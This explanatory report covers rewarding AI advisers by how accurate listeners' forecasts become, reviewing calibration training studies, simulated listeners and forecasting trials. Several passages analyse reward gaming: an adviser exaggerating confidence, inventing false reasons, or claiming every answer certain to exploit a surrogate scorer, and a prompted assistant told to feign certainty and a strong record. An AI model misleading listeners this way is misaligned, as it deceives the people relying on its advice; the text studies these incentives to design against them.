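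People respond to more than an AI's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments drifted towards the AI's stated confidence. This improved calibration for some people, but where calibration got worse, it was mostly because people had become overconfident, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. An adviser that exaggerates may therefore make its listeners harder to correct later. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy among people who had asked for advice.

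Understated probabilities sometimes improve people's calibration more than well calibrated ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type, before and after practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw corrected, well calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. In a later test without the AI, only the first group's calibration had improved, with the miscalibration part of the Brier loss falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Novices tend to give answers too close to 0% or 100%, and the cautious AI made their answers more moderate. The first group did not become clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart.

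Exaggerated advice therefore improved people's answers when they could see it, while understated advice improved their later judgment without it. A reward based on p1, reported a minute after the conversation, measures only the first effect.

### Making honesty pay

The developer could also score the adviser's own stated probability, s, and add the two losses together. With the listener who moves halfway from 40%, the adviser does best by saying 88% instead of 100%. If the score on s counts ten times as much as the score on p1, the adviser does best by saying 81%. Some exaggeration always remains, because a small enough exaggeration raises the loss on s by less than it lowers the loss on p1.

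It is cleaner to have a separate model supply the number and let the adviser write only the reasons. Turtel and colleagues trained models on the accuracy of their own forecasts, which gives a model no reward for exaggerating to help a listener. The listener who moves halfway would then end at 60%, and her expected loss in this example would be 0.20, compared with 0.17 if the number were exaggerated. The adviser could still exaggerate in its prose. A calibrated number also isn't always enough. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) cites a proof that a rational person who trusts an AI more when it is more confident may never make the best decisions, even if its confidence is calibrated. How far she falls short depends on how badly the AI's confidence fits with her own.

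Checking the adviser's claims against sources such as the committee minutes would deter invention if the fine for a false claim is large enough. Suppose a false claim would lower the listener's expected loss by 0.03 and the checker catches half of all false claims. The fine must then be more than 0.06. No message can lower the expected Brier loss by more than 1, so a fine above 2 would deter every false claim. But if the checker also wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a fine of 2 costs the adviser an expected 0.10 per true claim. An honest adviser that needed two claims to bring someone from 40% to 80% would pay an expected 0.20 in fines to earn 0.16, and would do better to make no checkable claims. Checking also does little about selection, since every statement in the prosecutor's slanted investigation could be true.

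Training listeners addresses the cause of the problem, because exaggeration gains nothing with someone who gives honest advice its proper weight. Li and Steyvers's participants learned in about nine minutes, but they saw the right answer after every round, while someone asking about a bill may wait six months to learn the outcome. They also learned about only one adviser. A person who has learned to treat an adviser's "75%" as an even chance will give the next version's advice too little weight if the developer makes it honest.

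Teaching people to be better calibrated in general is harder. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the usual courses combine expert teaching with personal feedback, often over several sessions, and measuring how miscalibrated someone is can take 100 or more judgments. The same paper cites evidence that neither telling people the outcomes nor showing them proper scores is enough to improve their calibration, so the developer shouldn't expect the scoring scheme to make listeners better calibrated.

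A practical scheme would probably use a number from a separately scored model, check advisers' factual claims, and keep fines small enough that honest advisers still make such claims. It would make p1 slightly less accurate in exchange for advice that people can take literally.

### Accurate beliefs with false reasons

An adviser can earn the same reward for an invented story as for a true account. Suppose the bill has a 70% chance of passing because three members have changed their votes. The adviser finds that listeners respond better to stories about personalities, so it tells a woman who starts at 40% that the committee chairman has dropped his opposition, which is false. She moves to 70%, just as she would have if she had heard about the votes. The harm from her false belief shows up later, or on other questions.

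She now also thinks there is a 90% chance that the chairman will support the next bill. The right figure is 20%, which is what she would have said before, so her expected loss on that question has risen from 0.16 to 0.65. If the chairman denies the story, she will go back to 40% on the first bill, although the three votes haven't changed. If one of the three members changes sides again, she won't know that the news matters. Scoring her on related questions and asking again after some news would reveal part of this damage, but only on the questions and news the developer thought to test.

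A good score over many questions, compared with a control group, shows that the adviser knew something and that its knowledge reached people, because it would be hard to bring listeners close to the right number repeatedly without knowing roughly what it was. The score is much weaker evidence of *legitimate* persuasion, meaning persuasion by reasons that the listener would still accept if she knew how the adviser had chosen them. In the example of the listener who moves halfway, the adviser that exaggerates scores better than the honest one.

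The developer could test for legitimacy by telling some listeners afterwards how the adviser chose its words and then asking for their probabilities again. The woman who believed the story about the chairman would drop back to 40%. Someone who learned that "100%" had meant 80% would fall from 70% to 60%, so learning the truth about the adviser would make her less accurate about the bill. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would not change her mind, because she already knew that the prosecutor had designed the investigation to get convictions. To catch that kind of selection, the developer has to compare what the adviser told the listener with everything it had read or could have looked up.

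## Training the AI with simulated listeners

To train an AI adviser with the score, a developer needs a listener's probability for each of the many messages the adviser writes. Band and colleagues trained their model in 1,500 steps of 512 passages each, or 768,000 scored passages in all. When they later tested the model on people, they paid $0.85 per task and allowed three minutes for it. At that rate, human judgments for the training run would have cost about $650,000 and taken 38,400 hours. Ten-minute conversations would have taken 128,000 hours. The developer would also have to wait for people's answers before each of the 1,500 updates, and would probably need several runs to find good settings.

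A developer will therefore do most of the training with a simulated listener and use real people only for tests. The adviser then learns what works on the simulation, so the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles people.

### From a trivia question to a reward

Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its text. The text can express confidence with percentages, phrases such as "I am fairly sure", or a list of possibilities. The same text may be calibrated for one reader but not for another who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

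The definition comes in stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest, the reader's probabilities for all the possible answers must match how often each is right. Whatever decision she faces, she can then do no better than act on her forecasts. In the weakest, only the probability of the answer she thinks most likely has to match. This guarantees good results for a narrower choice, between giving that answer and taking a fixed penalty for saying "I don't know". Band and colleagues' tests measured the weakest version.

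Their training starts with a trivia question with a known answer, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples. Another language model turns the question into an open-ended prompt asking for a paragraph about that book. The adviser sees only this prompt and writes the paragraph. The reader then gets the paragraph and the original question, much as someone might read about a subject and only later need a particular fact.

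Band and colleagues first taught the adviser, Meta's Llama 2 7B, to express doubt through *summary distillation*. For each of 10,000 prompts, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude 2, a larger model, merged them into one. Claude based the confidence of each claim on how often it appeared, so if six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give that title a 75% chance. Training on these summaries taught Llama to write such paragraphs in one attempt.

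Band and colleagues next built a simulated listener that takes little compute to run, which they call a surrogate reader. Claude read passages on 20,000 other questions and gave its forecasts, and two smaller models learned to imitate it. One extracts every possible answer from a passage, and the other assigns a probability to each answer. The surrogate mostly just has to copy the probabilities when a passage states them, as in one of the trained adviser's paragraphs, which gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%.

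In the last step, the adviser trained on 40,000 more questions. Its reward was the log score of the surrogate's forecast, so a forecast of 75% on *Treasure Island*, the right answer, scored ln 0.75 = −0.29. Hedging also improves the score when the adviser's best guess is wrong. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the trained adviser gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The right answer is the silencer, so this forecast scores ln 0.25 = −1.39. A comparison model, trained to be factually accurate, confidently named the machine gun. A reader who believed it would give the silencer no chance and would score −9.21, because Band and colleagues set a floor of 0.01% on probabilities.

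The surrogate learned from passages the adviser wrote before this last step, so it may be inaccurate on very different text. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when the adviser drifted from the starting model. If the adviser becomes ten times as likely to write a passage as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23, which cancels the gain from raising the right answer's probability from 50% to 63%.

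### Why the probabilities must add up to one

The surrogate assigns a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. An adviser could write both that the book is certainly *Treasure Island* and that it is certainly *Tom Sawyer*. If the surrogate then gave each book a probability of 1, the log score would be ln 1 = 0, the highest possible, whichever of the two was right. An adviser could get the top score on every question by saying that every plausible answer is certain.

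Band and colleagues prevent this by penalising any total other than 1. If f(a) is the surrogate's probability for answer a, and y is here the right answer, the reward is

ln f(y) − λ·|1 − Σ f(a)|.

Suppose the adviser believes *Treasure Island* has a 70% chance and *Tom Sawyer* 30%. If the surrogate ends up with those numbers, the expected reward is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. If it gives both books a probability of 1, the log score is 0, but the probabilities add up to 2, so the reward is −λ. That is higher than −0.61 if λ = 0.5, but far lower if λ = 5, the value Band and colleagues used.

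They prove that any λ above 1 is enough. Multiplying probabilities that add up to 1 by Z changes the log score by ln Z and adds a penalty of λ·|Z − 1|. If Z is above 1, ln Z is less than Z − 1, so the penalty outweighs the gain. If Z is below 1, the log score falls and the penalty still applies. The best total is therefore 1, and among forecasts with that total, the log score favours the adviser's true belief. A developer who asks only whether a bill will pass can avoid the problem by recording p1 and using 1 − p1 for the other outcome.

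### What the training achieved

Band and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B on new trivia questions, first with Claude as a simulated reader and then with human readers. Accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right, and calibration error is the expected calibration error of the reader's confidence in that answer.

| Version | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, people | Calibration error, people |
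|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After log-score training | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement came from summary distillation, before the scoring rule was used. The factual model seldom expressed doubt, so its readers were close to 100% confident every time, and their calibration error was the share of wrong answers. Summary distillation alone cut the error for people from 0.404 to 0.163. The log-score reward then cut it to 0.116, but the 95% intervals for the last two figures overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145). In the simulated test, which used 11,313 questions instead of about 1,000, the intervals are well apart.

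Readers' confidence varied widely and at each level was close to how often the answers were correct, so the low error did not come from giving every answer the same confidence. When Band and colleagues showed GPT-4 examples of such summaries, it was about as well calibrated as the small model. GPT-4 led to an error of 0.119 with the simulated reader, although it was right 80% of the time.

Calibration got worse on unfamiliar material. The error was 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones, where only 39% of top answers were right. Training for factual accuracy resulted in errors of 0.439 and 0.620 on the same sets. On biographies, which were not part of the training, the log-score model was also better calibrated claim by claim, with an error of 0.266 compared with 0.601. But both calibrated versions tended to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For example,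 the last claim in the *Treasure Island* paragraph, stated as certain, is that generations of readers have loved the book.

The test on people is weaker than it sounds, because each participant could see the correct answer. Participants reported how confident the passage made its top answer seem and whether that answer was right, with instructions to take the wording literally. Band and colleagues chose 15 people from 117 through two rounds of qualifying tests, then dropped five whose judgments of correctness had stopped agreeing well with Claude's. The results therefore show that careful people can identify the adviser's confidence from the text, but not that anyone came to believe the right thing.

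The experiment also differs from an adviser discussing a bill. Llama 2 7B is a small and now old model. Trivia questions have settled answers, so the only uncertainty was whether the model recalled them correctly. It wrote one passage and never had to answer an objection. Band and colleagues' guarantees for decisions also assume that the text can't affect the correct answer. That assumption is safe for trivia but may not be for advice about whether a bank will fail.

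The most important difference is that Band and colleagues told their readers, simulated and human, to ignore what they already knew. Such a reader has no p0 to weigh against the stated number, so she adopts it. She is the only type of listener with whom the adviser scores best by stating q honestly, so the experiment couldn't test whether the reward would lead to exaggeration with anyone else.

### A listener who only accepts or rejects

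*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler simulated listener, which only decided whether to accept an answer. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, gave ten responses of a sentence or two to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another copy of Mistral-7B played the listener, and was told to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only how confident each response sounded. The researchers blanked out the answer in each response, because the listener otherwise accepted most of the answers it would have given itself. A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 66%, the median in the training data.

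They then ranked the four possible results:

| Rank | Result |
|---|---|
| Best (tied) | The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one |
| Middle | The listener rejects a right answer |
| Worst | The listener accepts a wrong answer |

They used these rankings to build 13,785 pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. They then trained the speaker on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which makes a model more likely to write the better response of each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

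Five people then judged answers the model gave before and after training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out questions whose answers the judges already knew.

| People's decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This is better evidence about belief than Band and colleagues' test because the judges didn't know the answers, but five people and about 80 questions are a small sample.

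Part of the change came from the model declining to answer. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, with the simulated listener, it gave no answer 25% of the time, up from 1%. It mostly declined questions that the original model had got wrong. The original model had been right on only 33% of them, compared with 62% of the rest. Rewarding correct answers alone achieved less. Given a right and a wrong answer, the simulated listener was more inclined to accept the right one 54% of the time before training, 58% after training for correctness, and 74% after training with the listener's decisions.

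Training also changed the model's tone, so that it hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right. When asked which month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the original model answered December and claimed to remember reading about it in school. The trained model also answered December, but gave its confidence as 100% and its explanation as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that users would find this rude. A more serious problem is that a listener with no knowledge can't tell a true detail from an invented one, so an invented detail that gets a right answer accepted earns the same reward as a true one.

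Acceptance is also a poor substitute for a proper score, because it depends only on which side of a threshold the listener's probability falls. The instructions for the human judges gave 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −1 for accepting a wrong answer, and −0.5 for rejecting a right one. Suppose an adviser were scored with those points and its listener accepted any answer she thought more than 66% likely to be right. If the adviser thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right and leaves her at 60%, she rejects it, and the adviser's expected score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the adviser overstates the probability and pushes her to 70%, she accepts, and its expected score rises to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

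Lowering the threshold to 57%, where accepting and rejecting have equal expected scores, would remove that incentive. But an adviser who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right would still get the same points whether the listener ended at 70% or 99%. The developer could correct this by drawing a new threshold t at random for each conversation. Accepting a wrong answer would lose t points, and rejecting a right one would lose 1 − t. These losses match the costs in the example of the firm that could insure against the bill, and averaged over all thresholds they again equal half the Brier loss.

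### Scoring the model's own confidence

Other training methods leave the listener out. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) refer to work by Damani and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*) and Bani-Harouni and colleagues (*Rewarding Doubt*) that rewards a model with a proper score of its stated confidence. This training needs only that confidence and the right answer, so it costs less, and the developer doesn't have to worry about how well a simulation imitates people.

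A reward that scores only the adviser's stated probability ignores the rest of the message. Suppose the adviser writes three enthusiastic paragraphs about the bill's prospects and then correctly gives its probability of passing as 70%. The stated probability gets the best possible expected score, but a listener who remembers the enthusiasm may end at 90%, which adds 0.04 to her expected Brier loss. A reward based on p1, her probability after reading the message, would penalize the adviser for that added loss.

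The two rewards train different skills, and it makes sense to use them in order. A model can convey the bill's 70% chance only if it can forecast it, so the developer can first score the model's own forecasts against outcomes. The developer can then use the simulated listener to train the model to explain its forecast without leaving a false impression. Band and colleagues worked in a similar order, but the initial confidence came from the model's repeated answers rather than from a score.

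### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

It is easy to simulate someone reading a percentage, but harder to simulate someone reading a word like "likely". For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list of phrases and probabilities from an older study of people, in which "likely" meant 75% and "possible" meant 30%. If a real listener takes "likely" to mean 60%, an adviser that learned its vocabulary from that list will leave her 15 points too low whenever it believes 75%. Random misreadings would largely average out over a long training run, but consistent ones don't, because the adviser learns to choose whichever phrases work on the simulated listener. People's readings of the log-score model's confidence correlated at 0.89 with one another's, on a small sample, but at only 0.63 with Claude's.

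Simulating how someone changes her mind is even harder. Moore and colleagues compared people's belief changes during a conversation with those of three simulated listeners. The first was a language model prompted to play the person. The second was the same model with a description of how the person's beliefs fit together. The third kept an explicit network of probabilities. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span supports the claim that social media are making people stupid.

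When a message arrives, a language model splits it into points and rates how strongly each one supports the claim and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A formula then adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

GPT-5.4 rated 50 conversations of each kind for how human the listener seemed, including how her beliefs moved:

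| Listener | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Network of beliefs | 81.3 |
| Language model with a prompt | 64.7 |
| Language model told how the beliefs fit together | 64.2 |

Describing the simulated listener's beliefs in the prompt made no difference, while using a formula to calculate how those beliefs changed helped a lot. However, the judge was another language model, and a simulated listener can seem human without ending at the probability a person would reach.

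The choice of simulation affected which persuaders seemed good. Moore and colleagues found the ordinary prompted listener too responsive to a deliberately naive persuader. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved 0.076 towards that persuader's side, while the network listener moved 0.069 away. The simulation also affected how leading models ranked as persuaders. An adviser that trains with an overly agreeable listener can get a near-perfect score by stating its probability without giving reasons, and the developer won't notice this until people ignore the advice.

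In the network, Moore and colleagues made each simulated person respond to a particular style of argument, and some respond only to appeals to authority. This is questionable because, among 32 of their human participants, more appeals to authority were associated with less movement towards the persuader, and 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same pattern. Some people may still respond well to authority, but a developer should check how many do before including such listeners in the training.

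Cheng and colleagues instead told language models which formula to follow when they changed their beliefs. Besides the conservative listener and Grether's model, they included *motivated updating*, in which the listener chooses how much of her old belief to keep by weighing the comfort of keeping it against the drawback of departing from the evidence. Large models could follow all of these rules from a prompt, but small ones often failed. Extra training reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% on versions of the rules that they hadn't practised. Small models are cheaper to run, which matters because a training run may call on the simulated listener hundreds of thousands of times.

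With a formula, the developer knows exactly how the simulated listener responds and can vary that response. This is useful because the larger models follow Bayes' rule fairly closely by default, and people often don't. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model obeys a formula, but they didn't test whether the formula describes real people. To test that, the developer could record p0, the adviser's stated number and p1 for a few hundred people, then choose the mix of formulas that best predicts p1 for a held-out group of them.

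For simulated listeners, matching the variation in how much people change their beliefs matters more than matching the average change. About half of the people Moore and colleagues tracked hardly changed their beliefs and the rest changed them a lot, so a simulated listener who always changed by the average amount would resemble very few of them.

A method from Li and colleagues could help. Their model lists the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimates how common each one is, and predicts how the people who hold it will answer. It is trained on one person's answer at a time, with no label for what that person believes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each belief produced the answer, and the log score for each belief's prediction is weighted by that probability.

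Suppose half of a population would say yes with 90% probability and the other half with 10%. Predicting 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and has an expected log score of −0.69. Knowing each person's half and predicting 90% or 10% accordingly raises the expected score to −0.33. On surveys of opinion, judgments of whether conversations are safe, and reactions to art and photographs, the method reduced the error in predicting different groups' answers by up to 44% compared with the best alternative. But it predicts what people choose, not how they respond to advice, so a developer would have to retrain it on conversations with p0 and p1.

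Making the simulated listeners more realistic doesn't make the adviser more honest, because realistic listeners share people's reluctance to change their probability judgments, and that reluctance rewards the adviser for exaggerating. A developer who replaces a literal reader with a realistic listener therefore has a greater need to score the adviser's own stated probability separately.

### Rewarding each message

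A score at the end of a ten-minute conversation doesn't show which messages helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for ordinary persuasion, where the goal is to get someone to agree to a proposal. Its simulated person is a language model with a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. The persuader has to discover the reason during the conversation.

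After each reply, the software makes a copy of the conversation and asks the simulated person three yes/no questions, for example whether she is now more open to the proposal. It reads the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy. The real conversation continues unaffected by the questions, which isn't possible with a human listener.

Let B be the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The persuader's reward for each message is half the change in B, so these rewards add up to half the total change over the conversation. At the end, the persuader also gets a score ranging from +3 points for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a model that judges its strategy adds or subtracts up to 2 points. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version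 trained without rewards for each message and 25.8% for the best of five untrained models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Nothing in this reward depends on whether the proposal is a good one or the simulated person's new beliefs are true. But a developer could use the same technique for accuracy by asking the copy how likely the bill is to pass and rewarding each message for reducing the Brier loss. Suppose one message moves the simulated listener from 40% to 55%, and the next moves her to 70%:

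| Message | Reward if the bill passes | Reward if it fails | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 55% | 0.1575 | −0.1425 | +15 points |
| 55% to 70% | 0.1125 | −0.1875 | +15 points |
| Total | 0.27 | −0.33 | +30 points |

The totals equal the improvement reward for the whole conversation. On a single question, the outcome makes both messages look good or both look bad, so the adviser needs many questions to learn which kinds of message help.

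A language model's probability of answering "yes" to "Will the bill pass?" may differ from the percentage it would give if asked for one, so the developer should check that the two agree. Liu and colleagues divide the reward for the final decision by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts, but they don't divide the rewards for individual messages. An accuracy reward should also leave out the division, because dividing a proper score this way can change which probability earns the most reward.

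The accuracy version and the persuasion version would share almost all their code. If someone set y to 1 for every question, regardless of what had happened, the same program would train the adviser to push every listener towards "yes".

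## Testing the effect on real people's forecasts

An adviser that scores well with simulated listeners may only have learned what works on the simulation, so the developer has to test how it affects real people's forecasts. The tests of linguistic calibration and LACIE on people used trivia questions, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of events whose outcomes are not yet known.

A test should compare three sets of forecasts on the same questions: those of people working alone, those of people who have talked with the adviser, and the adviser's own. Suppose the mean Brier losses are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10. The adviser has helped, because people's loss fell by 0.04, but it would have fallen by 0.08 if they had copied the adviser's forecasts. A developer needs the first set to tell whether the adviser helped or harmed people's forecasts, and the third to see that they could have gained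 another 0.04. People working alone also need the same amount of time and the same access to the web as those who talk with the adviser, or the test will partly measure the effect of, say, ten more minutes of thought.

### How many questions a test needs

A reduction of 0.02 in Brier loss would be worth having. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites earlier results from ForecastBench in which the general public had a loss of 0.121 and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had 0.096. An adviser that lowered the public's loss by 0.02 would close most of that gap.

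To tell such a gain from luck, the developer can pair each loss with the adviser with a loss without it on the same question. Suppose the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs must be

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784.

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must exceed to count as significant, and 0.84 is the number of standard errors added to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Halving the gain to 0.01 would quadruple the number of pairs needed.

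A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that, for an event with probability q, the difference between the Brier losses of two forecasts b and p has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². When q is 0.5, the standard deviation equals the distance between the forecasts, so 0.2 corresponds to moving someone's forecast by twenty percentage points. To compare AI forecasters with market prices, they assumed a distance of fifteen points and needed about 350 questions to detect a gain of 0.02 with a one-sided test.

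The pairs must be independent, and answers to the same question are not. If 200 people all move from 40% to 70% on the bill, every one of them improves by 0.27 if it passes, and every one gets worse by 0.33 if it fails. Those 200 people provide one observation. In practice people start in different places and move by different amounts, so the correlation between their gains on the same question, ρ, will be below 1. With m pairs on each question, the number of questions needed is 784 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m:

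| Pairs on each question | Questions needed if ρ = 0.1 | Questions needed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 149 | 432 |
| 100 | 86 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 393 |

The trial needs at least 784ρ questions, however many people take part. If ρ is about 0.1, having ten people in each group answer each question seems a sensible compromise. The developer would then need 149 questions and, if each person answered ten of them, 149 people in each group. In practice, the developer would need somewhat more people, because someone who resists advice on one question probably resists it on the next.

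A trial with a thousand people and six questions can measure quite precisely how an assistant changed the answers to those six, but it gives much less information about how the assistant would affect answers to other questions.

### Six quantities and two assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI assistants for human forecasters. The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assigned chatbot. Each person answered six questions that would resolve at the end of December. After a first message, they could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

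Two groups had GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. For one group, the model's instructions described the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates and looking for evidence on both sides. For the other, they told it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty, and pretend to have an excellent record. The control group had an older, much weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

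People's average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the superforecasting GPT-4-Turbo assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant. Without one question, about Bitcoin, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave that question out, so they treat the results without it as exploratory. They published the same figures in a journal in 2025.

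The main questions all asked for quantities, and a participant's error was the distance between their answer and the true value. To combine the questions, Schoenegger and colleagues capped the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The table gives the resulting averages and the error of each assistant's own forecast when the researchers asked it directly.

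| Question | Error, control | Error, superforecasting assistant | Error, biased assistant | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
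| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

This trial therefore can't show whether the assistants improved anyone's calibration. A person who wants the smallest expected error should state her median, the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. She would give the same answer whether she was fairly sure of it or had almost no idea. The biased assistant, which never expressed uncertainty, could have made people badly overconfident without affecting these scores. Participants gave probabilities on three earlier questions, one of them about the price of petrol, but the researchers used those answers only to rate their forecasting skill. To test calibration,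 the researchers would have to ask for something like the probability that the Dow average closes above a stated level.

Surprisingly, even an assistant designed to give bad advice helped. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have made people deliberate more. Another possible explanation is that people's own guesses were much further off than the assistant's. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and a wild guess can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An assistant whose figure is 46% too high still gives them roughly the right order of magnitude. The control group's errors on this question varied so much that the biased assistant's users had an average error of only 3% of the standard deviation of those errors.

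The Bitcoin question fits this explanation. It asked for the hash rate, the amount of computing the network does each second, which is an enormous number. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer in the biased group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, which partly explains why it was closer to the truth.

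A forecast of 50% can't be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A biased assistant could therefore improve people's forecasts much less on yes/no questions, and the gains in this trial are probably a poor guide to how much a Brier loss would fall. The control group also had help from a model. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that people would do better without one, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

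The biased assistant may also have made the crowd's forecast worse while helping individuals. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median answer was 0.28 with the biased assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant. When people guess independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the median largely cancels their errors. It can't do this if an assistant makes everyone guess too high. With the Bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's users had the best median, so this result also depends on a single question. A developer testing an adviser that will talk to thousands of people should still score the median of their answers as well as each person's answer.

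### People who did worse with AI

An average can include both people who gained a lot and people who would have done better alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study that seems to have found both groups. Participants gave probabilities for 30 live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

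In the main study, 78 adults from Berkeley worked in teams of three, and each person entered a separate forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The losses are multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

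| Forecaster | People | Brier loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

Validators did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had said 50% every time. Ming attributes this to their using the model to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it. Cyborgs had a loss of 3.8, better than any of the four models, the best of which had a loss of 4.6. Their loss was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market.

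Ming assigned the styles after watching people work, so the differences in forecasting between styles may reflect what the people were already like. Cyborgs scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and reasoning ability, and in the group without AI, people who scored higher on each of these traits made better forecasts. The nine cyborgs might therefore have done well without AI. Similarly, people who start out with a firm and mistaken view may be more inclined to use a model to confirm it.

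The safer comparison is between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't. The AI users' average loss, weighted by group size, was about 13.6, compared with 14.7 for people without AI and 5.5 for the models. On average, access to a model closed only about an eighth of the gap between people's accuracy and the models'. The AI users' average depends heavily on nine Validators, whose 95% interval runs from 20.6 to 42.7.

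There are other reasons to wait for the larger study that Ming is preparing. Teammates discussed the questions, so their forecasts weren't independent. The 95% interval for people without AI is only 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Ming notes that the variation within groups was low, but luck alone should produce a much wider spread when each person answers only ten questions. For example, someone who correctly says 80% about ten unrelated events has an expected loss of 16, with a standard deviation of about 7.6. One participant was excluded because of a negative Brier score. An average of squares can't be negative, so this suggests an error in the data or the calculation.

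Another 30 people used a small model that had been retrained to ask questions instead of giving answers. Nine of them became Cyborgs, compared with nine of the 42 or so people with ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who would probably have copied an answer couldn't, and their loss was 14.9, about the same as without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at only about 1 or 2 out of 10. A developer who wants listeners to think for themselves may therefore have to accept less accurate forecasts from most of them, at least with a model this weak.

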